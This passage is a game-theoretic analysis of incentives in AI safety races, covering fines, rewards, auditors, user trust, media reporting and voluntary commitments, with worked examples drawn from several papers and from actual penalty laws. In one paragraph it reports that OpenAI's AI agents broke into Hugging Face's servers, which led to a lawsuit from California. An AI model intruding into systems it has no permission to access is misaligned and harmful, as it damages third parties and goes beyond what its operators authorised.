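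Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and find that it occurs in the innovation zone when punishment is very efficient. The sanction that slows both sides equally avoids it, because it never makes Safe risk-dominant when the risk is below 1 − 1/s. An ordinary fine can cause over-regulation. At a risk of 0.2, any expected fine above 0.7 makes Safe dominant and leaves each developer 0.1 worse off.

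They also study developers who reward each other. A rewarder is always Safe, and gives up some speed to speed up a rival that is Safe too. Rewarders are risk-dominant against Unsafe developers when

p_r > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed spent)/(3s)

Rewards therefore help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, the threshold at s = 1.5 drops from 0.78 to 0.44. Rewarders remain rare, because a Safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any does better. They help indirectly, by displacing Unsafe developers before ordinary Safe developers displace them.

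In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces Unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, unless the rewards are both expensive and very efficient. In the innovation zone, rewards do no harm because Unsafe developers take over again from the Safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are more prudent while the level of risk is unknown, and that strong sanctions suit technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft or medical products.

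The uncertainty is a serious obstacle. Han, Santos and colleagues point out in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that data on a technology's risks are usually missing early on, when a regulator would have to decide. One response is to sanction only developers that broke a voluntary commitment, as Han (2022) summarises in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*.

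The advice to prefer rewards also does not account for harm to the public, and neither do the zones. If an apparently low-risk race could injure many outsiders, choosing the weaker tool might be the worse mistake.

### How real penalties compare

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue gains $200 million by skipping precautions if its rival is Safe, and loses $400 million by staying Safe if its rival is Unsafe. The expected fine must then exceed $200 million to make Safe/Safe an equilibrium, $300 million to satisfy the sum rule and $400 million to make Safe dominant. If the authorities detect one violation in four, the fine for a detected violation must exceed four times these amounts, or $800 million, $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion.

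These figures are illustrative, but they help in judging the size of the fines under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An earlier version allowed fines ten times as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

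| Maximum penalty | Amount | Expected fine at 25% detection | Share of the $300 million needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.25 million | 0.08% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $0.75 million | 0.25% |
| RAISE Act before amendment, first violation | $10 million | $2.5 million | 0.8% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $300 million | $75 million | 25% |

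The New York fine is too small under almost any plausible assumptions. The Act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. The fine also covers only part of what counts as Unsafe here. A developer can be fined for failing to publish required documents, making prohibited statements, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own safety framework, but not for writing a weak framework and following it.

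The Act may do more good through the information it produces, since published frameworks and incident reports could give developers in a stag hunt enough confidence in one another to choose Safe.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to satisfy the sum rule in some cases. It is three percent of annual turnover, or about eleven days of revenue. If detection is certain, the fine satisfies the rule when the average of greed and fear is worth less than eleven days of revenue. If the chance of detection is 25%, the average must be worth less than about three days. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would cost eleven days of revenue if it reduced sales by about a quarter during those six weeks.

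The probability of detection is unclear, partly because enforcement is so new. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, some of which concerned safety and security. Providers can face fines for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which makes violations harder to hide. The calculation treats the probability of detection as fixed, although regulators choose how thoroughly to investigate.

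A developer can also lose more than the fine. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The state wants $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), so a court would have to count 480,000 violations to reach the $1.2 billion in the example. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

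A penalty of that kind grows with the reward for cutting corners, so the court doesn't have to estimate greed and fear in advance. Suppose the court takes an Unsafe developer's whole payoff with probability d. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, Safe/Safe becomes an equilibrium when d exceeds 25%, and the sum rule favours Safe when d exceeds 50%. If the court takes only the extra profit from skipping precautions, greed shrinks but stays positive unless detection is certain, so a developer who might escape detection still gains on average.

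The EU's strongest sanction may be its power to keep a model off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to restrict access since August 2, 2026. If the developer in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it $2 billion in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss is $500 million before subtracting any costs the developer saves, which is more than the $400 million needed to make Safe dominant.

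## When regulators and users also choose

The expected fine F depends on how hard a regulator looks for violations and sometimes on whether anyone uses the product. Regulators and users have their own costs to consider, and even a large fine won't deter unsafe development if no one has a reason to enforce it.

### Paying private regulators

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova and colleagues model a market where the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a private regulator to check that it meets them. (The 2024 journal version calls these regulators auditors.) The regulator first chooses between thorough detection, which catches an Unsafe developer 60% of the time in the main example, and cheap detection, which never catches one. Developers see this choice before making their own.

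In that example, a regulator slows any developer it catches to half the speed of a Safe one. The caught developer still has a one-in-three chance of beating a Safe rival. The table applies this to the race with s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.7. It gives payoffs in units of B/W and restores the factor s where the printed payoffs omit it.

| Detection rate | R | S | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
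| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Stag hunt, Safe needs 82% confidence |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.22 | Stag hunt, Safe needs 72% confidence |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.22 | Stag hunt, Safe needs 41% confidence |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | Safe dominant |

Safe/Safe becomes risk-dominant at a detection rate of about 22%, and Safe becomes dominant at about 33%. Most of the change comes from S, because slowing down the Unsafe developer also gives its Safe rival a good chance of winning the race, while a fine only takes money from the Unsafe developer.

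At a detection rate of 60%, the sum rule favours Safe above a risk of 0.41 instead of 0.78. The 0.41 threshold is close to 0.33, the risk above which developers earn more if they all choose Safe. Bova and colleagues therefore consider a rate of around 60% about right, and warn that a much higher rate would cause over-regulation.

Thorough detection costs the regulator 1 more than cheap detection, so the government has to make it worthwhile. It could pay a *bounty* for each Unsafe developer caught, or it could pay every regulator and take the money back from those that miss a violation, which the paper calls a *vigilant incentive*. The table shows a regulator's profit when either payment is 1.2.

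| Developers are | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cheap | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always Unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because developers who can see how thorough their regulator is will adapt to it. A thorough regulator then has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. A bounty above 1.67 would make thorough detection worthwhile against developers who are always Unsafe, but no bounty makes it worthwhile against developers who adapt. In the simulations, regulators settle on cheap detection and developers in the dilemma zone stay Unsafe.

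The vigilant incentive pays a regulator for deterring violations, even when there are none to find. It is effective against adaptive developers if the payment exceeds the extra cost of thorough detection divided by 1 − p_l², where p_l is the cheap regulator's detection rate. If the extra cost is 1 and p_l is zero, the payment must exceed 1.

If developers would choose Unsafe whatever the regulator did, a thorough regulator has only a 36% chance of catching both and keeping its payment. Thorough detection is then worthwhile only if the payment exceeds about 2.8. With a payment between 1 and 2.8, regulators therefore invest in thorough detection only where it can change behaviour. A government regulator that was always thorough would remove the dilemma zone completely, but it would also slow developers in races where speed scores higher on the model's welfare measure.

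The first row shows that once developers are Safe out of habit, a cheap regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2. Regulators then grow complacent, some developers return to Unsafe, and the simulated regulators never all become thorough.

The scheme also needs someone to discover the failures that regulators miss, so the government still needs its own inspectors. In the model, the government discovers all of these failures. If it discovered only half, a cheap regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1.

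Bounties can also arise unintentionally. Bova and colleagues point out that a rating system has the same effect if it favours regulators who report many violations. They also note that a bounty tempts regulators to exaggerate what they find.

### When enforcing never pays

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add users to the model. A user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer chooses Safe or Unsafe, and a regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. With the paper's usual values, these are the payoffs when the user adopts:

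| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4μ | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4μ | 4 | 4 |

Here μ (written ε by Alalawi and colleagues) is the fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from an unsafe system. It is negative if the system does more harm than good. If the user doesn't adopt, a Safe developer still gets −0.5 (its safety cost), an enforcing regulator gets −0.5 (its enforcement cost), and everyone else gets 0.

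Let x be the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who enforce. A punishment u reaches an Unsafe developer only if it meets both, so a developer gains from being Safe when

u · x · z > safety cost

The left-hand side is the expected fine, which now depends mostly on users and regulators. In the example, u is 1.5 and the safety cost is 0.5, so x times z must exceed one third for Safe to have the higher payoff. If 60% of users adopt and half of regulators enforce, the expected fine is 0.45, and Unsafe still has the higher payoff.

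Harsher punishment fails to deter Unsafe development because enforcing lowers a regulator's payoff. In the table, the loss is 0.5 when the developer is Safe and 1 when it is Unsafe. If users don't adopt, enforcing brings only a loss. Regulators who copy their more successful peers therefore stop enforcing, so z falls to zero and the expected fine falls with it, however large u is. Developers then choose Unsafe. Users still adopt the technology if μ is positive and reject it if μ is negative.

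One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues consider is to reward regulators for catching Unsafe developers, which is again a bounty. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of carrying out the punishment by 1.5 and all users adopt. Enforcing is then worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are Unsafe. Once enforcement pushes the share below that, regulators ease off and Unsafe development returns. In the simulations, developers and regulators cycle around a point where two-thirds of developers are Safe and one-third of regulators enforce. If unsafe systems harm users on balance, users never come to trust the technology.

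The other remedy is *conditional trust*, where users can see a regulator's reputation and adopt only if it enforces. In the model, regulators get their funding from adoption, so a lax regulator now loses it. If all developers are Safe, a regulator gains from enforcing when

regulator's funding · x > cost of enforcement

With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, only one user in eight has to be conditionally trusting. Unlike a bounty, this incentive doesn't disappear when developers behave well, so Safe development with enforcement and adoption can last. But if enforcement costs 5, no number of conditionally trusting users can make it worthwhile in a Safe industry. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise capable evaluators, since testing the most advanced systems takes scarce experts and computing power.

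### Journalists as a source of information

Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators do their job. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) let commentators supply that information, and compare reporting on regulators with reporting on developers.

In the model, accurate reporting on developers can lead them to choose Safe without any enforcement. Users avoid unsafe products, so an Unsafe developer sells nothing, and Safe is more profitable whenever revenue from adoption exceeds the safety cost. Reporting on regulators works only if regulators' funding also exceeds their enforcement costs and the punishment exceeds developers' safety costs.

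Commentators have to be willing to investigate, though. In the main example, a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time and loses 1 in reputation for each mistake. If every user follows their advice, any reward for being right makes investigating worthwhile when an investigation costs 0.5, but the reward has to exceed 9 when it costs 5.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows that media can sometimes encourage safe development without a regulator. Users in the model can always adopt, never adopt, pay for good reporting that identifies a developer correctly 90% of the time, or follow free reporting that is right only half the time. Only the users of good reporting treat Safe and Unsafe developers differently. With a benefit of 0.4 per adoption and a safety cost of 0.1, the payoffs imply that Safe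 developers earn more than Unsafe ones when at least 31% of users pay for good reporting.

But when nearly all developers are Safe, paying for news about them wastes money. Users start to adopt blindly, Unsafe developers take advantage, and good reporting becomes worth buying again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that this cycle can keep safety fairly common, but that it doesn't always start. Of about 1.2 million starting mixtures, 38.6% ended with every developer Unsafe and no user adopting. In one pair of runs with the same payoffs, an industry that began 50% Safe entered the cycle, while one that began 45% Safe collapsed.

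Their simulations of finite populations gave more hopeful results. Users and developers in these simulations occasionally tried something new, and they regularly escaped the collapsed state. However, the model covers only harm to the person using the product. A user has little reason to pay for reporting on dangers that fall mostly on other people.

### "Risk-dominant" when developers play against users

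*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the same pair of users and developers over repeated encounters, and defines trust as checking less often. Users have five strategies. The first two are to always adopt and to never adopt. The third is to adopt, check every round, and stop using the product after a harmful round. In the fourth, users start the same way as in the third but check only occasionally after several safe rounds in a row. In the fifth, they also start that way, but give up and check only occasionally after several unsafe rounds.

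The paper compares strategies in pairs and gives the conditions under which one risk-dominates the other. In the table, b_c and b_u are the developer's and user's benefits from adoption, c is the safety cost, v is the punishment, r is the number of rounds and ε is the cost of a check.

| Opponent | Strategy change | Published condition | Follows from the payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who always adopt | Safe to Unsafe | c > v | Yes |
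| Users who never adopt | Safe to Unsafe | c > 0 | Yes |
| Users who check (all three kinds) | Safe to Unsafe | b_c(1 − r) + rc > v | Yes |
| Safe developers | Always adopt to never adopt | b_u > 0 | Reversed |
| Safe developers | Check every round to always adopt | ε > 0 | Yes |
| Safe developers | Check every round to check less after safe rounds | Depends on c | No, it pays whenever checks cost anything |
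| Unsafe developers | Always adopt to never adopt | μb_u > 0 | Reversed |
| Unsafe developers | Always adopt to check every round | rε > μb_u(1 − r) | Reversed |
| Unsafe developers | Check every round to check less after unsafe rounds | Depends on c | No, it pays whenever checks cost anything |

The conditions for developers are correct, but most of those for users are not. A user facing Safe developers gains from adopting when b_u is positive, which is consistent with the paper's own discussion. Two other conditions include the developer's safety cost, which doesn't affect a user's payoff.

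Even the correct conditions use "risk-dominant" in an unusual way. Developers in this model compete with nobody. Each one meets a user, and its payoff is the same whether other developers are Safe or Unsafe. If all users always adopt, a Safe developer earns b_c − c and an Unsafe one earns b_c − v. In the notation for two developers, R and S are both b_c − c, and T and P are both b_c − v. The sum rule becomes

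2(b_c − c) > 2(b_c − v), or v > c

Here, the risk-dominant strategy is simply the one with the higher payoff. Greed and fear are both c − v, so the separate thresholds for a fixed fine merge into one, and a developer's beliefs about its rivals don't matter. Population size no longer affects the threshold either, because an Unsafe developer no longer hurts the others. With Z developers, the ratio of Safe's fixation probability to Unsafe's is e^(β(Z − 1)(v − c)), which exceeds 1 exactly when v exceeds c. When Alalawi and colleagues write that enforcing "risk dominates" not enforcing, they are also only comparing payoffs, since their regulators don't play against one another either.

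### Customers who leave after being harmed

The result changes sharply when users stop adopting after a harmful round. Take the paper's values of b_c = 4, c = 0.5 and r = 10. A Safe developer keeps its customer for all ten rounds and earns 3.5 per round. An Unsafe one makes a single sale, which averages 0.4 per round before any punishment. By the published condition, Unsafe wins only if

4 × (1 − 10) + 10 × 0.5 = −31 > v

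A punishment can't be negative, so Safe wins even with no punishment. To reverse this, the regulator would have to pay developers more than 31 for an unsafe sale.

The condition given by Bashir and colleagues implies that longer interaction favours Safe whenever a Safe sale is profitable, because an Unsafe developer loses another sale in each additional round. This contradicts their comment that longer interactions keep unsafe strategies attractive unless penalties grow to match. For r rounds, the left-hand side of the condition is b_c − r(b_c − c), or 4 − 3.5r with these values. It is 0.5 for one round, −3 for two and −31 for ten, so two rounds are enough to make punishment unnecessary. If users always adopt, the number of rounds makes no difference.

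Only some users need to be this careful. Suppose the punishment is 0.1, far below the safety cost, and users either check every round or always adopt. Safe then has the higher payoff as long as more than about 11% of users check.

### Risk dominance between two populations

Harsanyi and Selten's criterion applies to users and developers when their choices form a coordination game. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) distinguishes a single population, whose members play one another, from two populations, where each side's payoffs depend on what the other does. The second case requires the full product test because the two sides have different payoffs.

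This example includes only users who always or never adopt, and sets μ at −0.2, so unsafe AI harms them slightly. Each cell gives the user's payoff first.

| | Developer: Safe | Developer: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **User: adopts** | 4, 3.5 | −0.8, 4 − v |
| **User: does not adopt** | 0, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Adoption with Safe development is an equilibrium when v exceeds 0.5. No adoption with Unsafe development is an equilibrium whatever the punishment. At the good equilibrium, the user would lose 4 by switching and the developer would lose v − 0.5. At the bad one they would lose 0.8 and 0.5. The good equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant when

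4(v − 0.5) > 0.8 × 0.5, or v > 0.6

For any negative μ, the condition is v > (1 − μ)c, which is stricter than v > c because it accounts for users' fear of being harmed. If unsafe AI hurt users as much as safe AI helped them, μ would be −1 and the punishment would have to be more than twice the safety cost. When v lies between c and this higher threshold, the published condition favours Safe when users adopt, but the risk-dominant equilibrium is still the one in which nobody adopts.

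The basins of attraction here depend on two starting shares, not one. If v is 1, developers prefer Safe when more than half of users adopt, and users prefer to adopt when more than a sixth of developers are Safe. If both shares start above these levels, the industry becomes Safe and users adopt. If both start below, adoption collapses. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends partly on which side adjusts faster. A regulator could therefore rescue a distrusted industry by influencing either developers or users, for instance by certifying products so that users return before developers give up on safety.

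### The cost of checking

If users check every round instead of adopting blindly, the good equilibrium becomes much stronger. With no punishment and a checking cost of 0.1, the product of the losses is about 12.1 at the good equilibrium and 0.09 at the bad one. The bad equilibrium becomes risk-dominant only if checking costs more than 3.4, out of a benefit of 4.

In simulations with all five user strategies, safe development breaks down at a much lower checking cost. Bashir and colleagues set the punishment at 0.1 and the safety cost at 0.5, and start with equal numbers of every strategy. When the checking cost is low, developers quickly become Safe. When it is 0.5, safety rises and falls in cycles. When it is 1, users stop checking, developers turn Unsafe and adoption collapses.

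The two-strategy test misses this because it leaves out users who adopt blindly. When developers are Safe, these users get the same benefit as users who check, without the cost of checking. Blind adoption therefore spreads, and developers can then gain by being Unsafe. The main threat to the good equilibrium is complacency, which a comparison with the bad equilibrium doesn't measure.

Users who check less after several safe rounds help slow this process. With the paper's settings, they check in each of the first three rounds and then a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a Safe developer, they check less than half as often as users who check every round, so blind trust has a smaller advantage over them.

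Bashir and colleagues also simulate users and developers who learn by trial and error from their own results instead of copying others. In the base case, a small group of these partly trusting users keeps most developers Safe even at a checking cost of 1, but safety disappears at a cost of 2. If the learners try a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers are still Safe at a cost of 2, because frequent experiments keep some careful users around even when checking seems not to be worth its cost.

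The paper concludes that safe, widely adopted AI needs both easy checking and penalties larger than the safety cost. Its simulations suggest that easy checking can go a long way without large penalties, since developers became Safe with a punishment only a fifth of the safety cost. That result may not last, because users in a Safe industry still do slightly better by trusting blindly. A punishment above the safety cost removes this problem, since developers then prefer Safe even if no user checks. Where regulators can't impose one, standard documentation and independent evaluations that anyone can read would make it easier for users to keep checking.

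## Safety that depends on what rivals do

A customer who leaves after one harmful round can make Unsafe development unprofitable without any fine. A rival can do something similar by staying Safe only as long as the other developer does. Skyrms showed that such a plan can turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Risk dominance is a harder test, and whether the plan passes it depends on how much the developers care about later rounds.

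### Two thresholds for a repeated game

Two developers play the same prisoner's dilemma round after round, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the game ends. A patient developer that sees a 25% chance of each round being the last has a δ of 0.75. *Conditional safety* means playing Safe until the rival plays Unsafe, and Unsafe from then on. Set against a developer that is always Unsafe, it gives these totals for the developer choosing the row:

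| | Rival: conditional | Rival: always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Always Unsafe** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Two conditional developers earn R in every round. If only one is conditional, it earns S and the other earns T in the first round, and both earn P afterwards.

Conditional safety is an equilibrium when R/(1 − δ) is at least T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

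δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Applying the sum rule to the totals, the two δP/(1 − δ) terms cancel and leave R − P > (1 − δ)(T − S). Conditional safety is therefore risk-dominant when

δ > (T − S − R + P)/(T − S)

In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) derived their criterion from a set of axioms, much as Harsanyi and Selten had done for one-shot games. The discount factor above which the criterion selects cooperation is always higher than the minimum at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. If mutual cooperation pays R = 3, mutual defection pays P = 2, and a lone defector gets T = 4 while the cooperator gets S = 0, the minimum is 0.5 and the criterion's threshold is 0.75.

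| δ | Expected number of rounds | Belief needed to choose conditional safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | None is enough |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20% |

Repetition lowers greed by δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) but leaves fear at P − S, because a conditional developer loses to an always-Unsafe one only in the first round. That first-round loss is why S appears in the second threshold but not in the first. In Skyrms's version S is 1 instead of 0, which lowers the second threshold to 0.67. At his δ of 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but always defecting is risk-dominant. The distinction between equilibrium and risk dominance matters in practice, since Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, find high cooperation only where cooperating is still the better choice under considerable doubt about whether the other player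 will cooperate.

A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so comparing just two needs a defence. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, explain that Harsanyi and Selten defined their general method only for finite games and that nobody has found a direct extension. They argue that the two-strategy comparison is enough here. Any two cooperative strategies earn R per round with each other, and none does better against an always-Unsafe rival than one that switches after the first round. If conditional safety fails the test, every more forgiving plan fails too. (Copying the rival's previous move does equally well in this comparison.)

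The agreement also holds only if the developers don't know which round is the last. If they did, both would choose Unsafe in that round. Neither would then have anything to lose by choosing Unsafe in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, back to the first.

### Promises and poor visibility

A promise can help by changing what the rival believes. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, replaces the even odds that risk dominance assumes with a probability p that the other player will cooperate. For the payoffs above, conditional safety is worthwhile when δ is at least 1 − p/2. Andres suggests p = 0.9 for players who have talked, which lowers the required δ to 0.55. Aumann's doubt still applies, though, because an always-Unsafe developer earns more against a conditionally safe rival than against another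 Unsafe one.

Both thresholds also assume that each developer sees at once what the other has done. Relaxing this raises them:

| What a conditional developer sees | Equilibrium from δ = | Risk-dominant above δ = |
|---|---|---|
| Every Unsafe round, immediately | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Every Unsafe round, but one round late | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Half of all Unsafe rounds | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Every Unsafe round, plus a 10% chance of a false alarm per round | 0.56 | 0.83 |

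In the second row, δ² replaces δ because an Unsafe developer gets two rounds before the rival responds. Deliberately overlooking a first offence has exactly the same effect. False alarms act like a shorter future, since cooperation can collapse by mistake in any round.

Less drastic responses can withstand some of this noise. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) shows that above Blonski and colleagues' threshold there is an equilibrium robust to imperfect monitoring. In that equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise after any other outcome.

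### A short race for a large prize

Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy in their race model that starts Safe and then copies what the rival did in the previous round. For a large prize, adding this strategy makes safety no easier to sustain, since the threshold stays at 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 when s = 1.5. When the small terms in the example are kept, the strategy lowers the threshold only from 0.775 to 0.769.

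A conditional developer loses to an always-Unsafe rival because it falls behind in the first round, doing 1 round of work while the rival does 1.5. Both then run at the same speed, so the gap never closes, and the rival wins the entire prize with a lead of half a round in a race of 100. The conditional developer gets almost nothing, just as an always-Safe one would.

That is a severe rule for such a close finish. If the conditional developer instead has a chance h of taking the prize, and runs the same risk of disaster as its rival, the threshold becomes

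p_r > 1 − 1/((3 − 4h)s)

A one-in-four chance lowers it to 0.67. With an even chance it falls to 0.33, where Safe/Safe starts to give both developers a higher payoff, so the dilemma zone disappears. Whether conditional safety is useful in a short race therefore depends on how much a small early lead is worth.

A developer could also stay Safe for 99 rounds and skip precautions in the last. It would finish just ahead of a conditional rival, which would have no time left to respond. The model makes the risk of disaster proportional to the share of Unsafe rounds, so this developer would face only a hundredth of the risk of one that is always Unsafe. Even at p_r = 0.9, its payoff would roughly double, from 50 per round to 99. The published analysis doesn't allow this strategy. If it did, conditional safety would not be an equilibrium at any level of risk.

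In the newer race that Fernández Domingos and Han study, the finish is random, so players don't know which round will be the last. Their analysis also adds a strategy that plays Unsafe first and then copies the rival. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reconstructs the model, the most common strategy is to always play Unsafe at a risk of 0.10, to play Unsafe first and then copy the rival at 0.60, and to be conditionally safe at 0.90. At intermediate risks, therefore, the most common strategy in the model is to take an early lead and slow down only if the rival plays Safe.

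### Long races and the reversed dilemma

In a very long race, the prize is worth little per round and the developers live on their revenue. A half-round lead no longer matters, so a conditional developer can match an Unsafe rival at almost no cost. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the payoffs per round are:

| | R | S | T | P | Sum rule favours it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe against always Unsafe** | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4(1 − p_r) | 2(1 − p_r) | 0.64 |
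| **Conditional against always Unsafe** | 1 | 2 | 2(1 − p_r) | 2(1 − p_r) | 0.25 |

Developers earn more when all are Safe than when all skip precautions only if 1 > 2(1 − p_r), so the risk p_r must exceed 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is reversed because the sum rule favours conditional safety even though developers would earn more if all of them skipped precautions. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range.

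Suppose a regulator catches half of all Unsafe rounds and the offender loses that round's revenue. The sum rule then favours always-Safe development at every level of risk, but developers would still earn more from Unsafe development at risks below 0.33. Detection therefore widens the range of risks at which the rule favours Safe development even though Unsafe development would earn developers more. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring can raise welfare in this range. Their measure of welfare counts only developers' payoffs, so the finding is no reason to relax monitoring of a technology that could hurt anyone else.

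Even on the developers' own terms, the reversed dilemma is doubtful. At a risk of 0.4, the second row of the table gives this game:

| | Rival: conditional | Rival: always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional** | 1 | 2 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In this game of chicken, a large population that shifts towards whichever strategy earns more settles at 80% conditional. Everyone then earns 1.2, the same as if all were Unsafe. The loss appears only if conditional safety takes over completely, as it can in simulations where one strategy always takes over the population before any player tries a different one.

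The 2 in the top right corner is also hard to justify. It belongs to a developer that has been Unsafe in every round but the first, yet runs no risk of disaster. Han and colleagues' own rule would give it nearly the full risk. Applying that rule lowers the 2 to 1.2, and the sum rule then favours conditional safety only above a risk of 0.5. The reversed dilemma between 0.25 and 0.5 vanishes. (It also vanishes in their extension where a disaster at the Unsafe developer wipes out its rival's payoff too.)

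The same correction matters more with several developers. With five developers, and b raised to 6 so that safety is still profitable, the reversed dilemma occurs between 0.17 and 0.83 according to the published formulas, but disappears when the missing risk is included.

Conditional safety still has a more modest benefit. Between 0.5 and 0.64, developers would earn more if all were Safe, and conditional safety is risk-dominant even though always-Safe development is not. Conditional safety may not last, because conditional developers, like peer punishers, can dwindle by chance when nobody is Unsafe.

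### Agreeing before the race starts

In a short race, a conditional developer learns too late what kind of rival it has. A commitment made before the race can solve this. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a stage in which each of two developers can offer to be Safe throughout. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that refuses can be Unsafe without punishment.

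There are five strategies:

- *Committed punishers* offer to commit. They are Safe if the rival commits, Unsafe if it refuses, and they punish a rival that breaks its word.
- *Committed non-punishers* do the same but leave punishment to others.
- *Cheats* commit and are Unsafe anyway.
- *Open refusers* decline and are Unsafe.
- *Independent Safe developers* decline but are Safe regardless.

Committing slightly reduces a player's payoff in each round. A player that breaks its commitment loses some speed, and so does a rival that punishes it. In a second version, an outside institution punishes the cheat and the rival loses nothing.

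Han and colleagues rely on simulations for their results, but a simple condition follows from the payoffs. When a committed punisher meets an open refuser, both are Unsafe, so S and T both equal P. The sum rule becomes R + P > P + P, or R > P. Ignoring the cost of committing, this means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

At s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.33 instead of 0.78, so committed safety is risk-dominant over open refusal wherever Safe/Safe gives both developers a higher payoff. Fear drops to zero because a developer loses nothing if its rival declines the offer, so it can make the offer without any particular trust in its rival. These results depend on committed developers' threat to go Unsafe against refusers. If they stayed Safe, the threshold would return to 0.78.

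The condition also holds for more than two developers, if a commitment takes effect only when all of them join and everyone races otherwise. With five developers, the threshold is 0.94 without commitments and still 0.33 with them. The weakness of such an agreement is that any one developer can prevent it by refusing to join.

Voluntary commitments avoid over-regulation because developers can decline them. At a risk of 0.2, very efficient punishment of all Unsafe development cuts developers' payoffs from 0.6 to 0.5. If commitments are voluntary, developers refuse them, race openly and still get 0.6. In the simulations, developers who openly refuse to commit prevail at low risk, those who commit and punish prevail at intermediate risk, and independent Safe developers prevail at high risk. The regulator doesn't have to know which case applies, so the early shortage of data on risk matters less.

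Voluntary safety works only if developers know the danger and bear it themselves. A company whose product mostly endangers other people can refuse safety measures and lose nothing, and this qualifies as a success in the model. The case for leaving safety voluntary is strongest where an accident would ruin the developer itself.

### Catching and punishing a breach

Refusers are only half of the problem. A commitment also has to withstand cheats, and here the result depends on the sanction. For s = 1.5:

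| Speed lost by the cheat | Speed lost by the punisher | Favoured over refusers above | Favoured over cheats above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | Any risk |

Without a sanction, commitments achieve little, because cheats do as well as Unsafe developers did before. In the middle row, cheating can still succeed between 0.33 and 0.60, and cheats appear in Han and colleagues' simulations when punishment is inefficient. In the last row, the punisher continues at a speed of 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes the cheat and wins.

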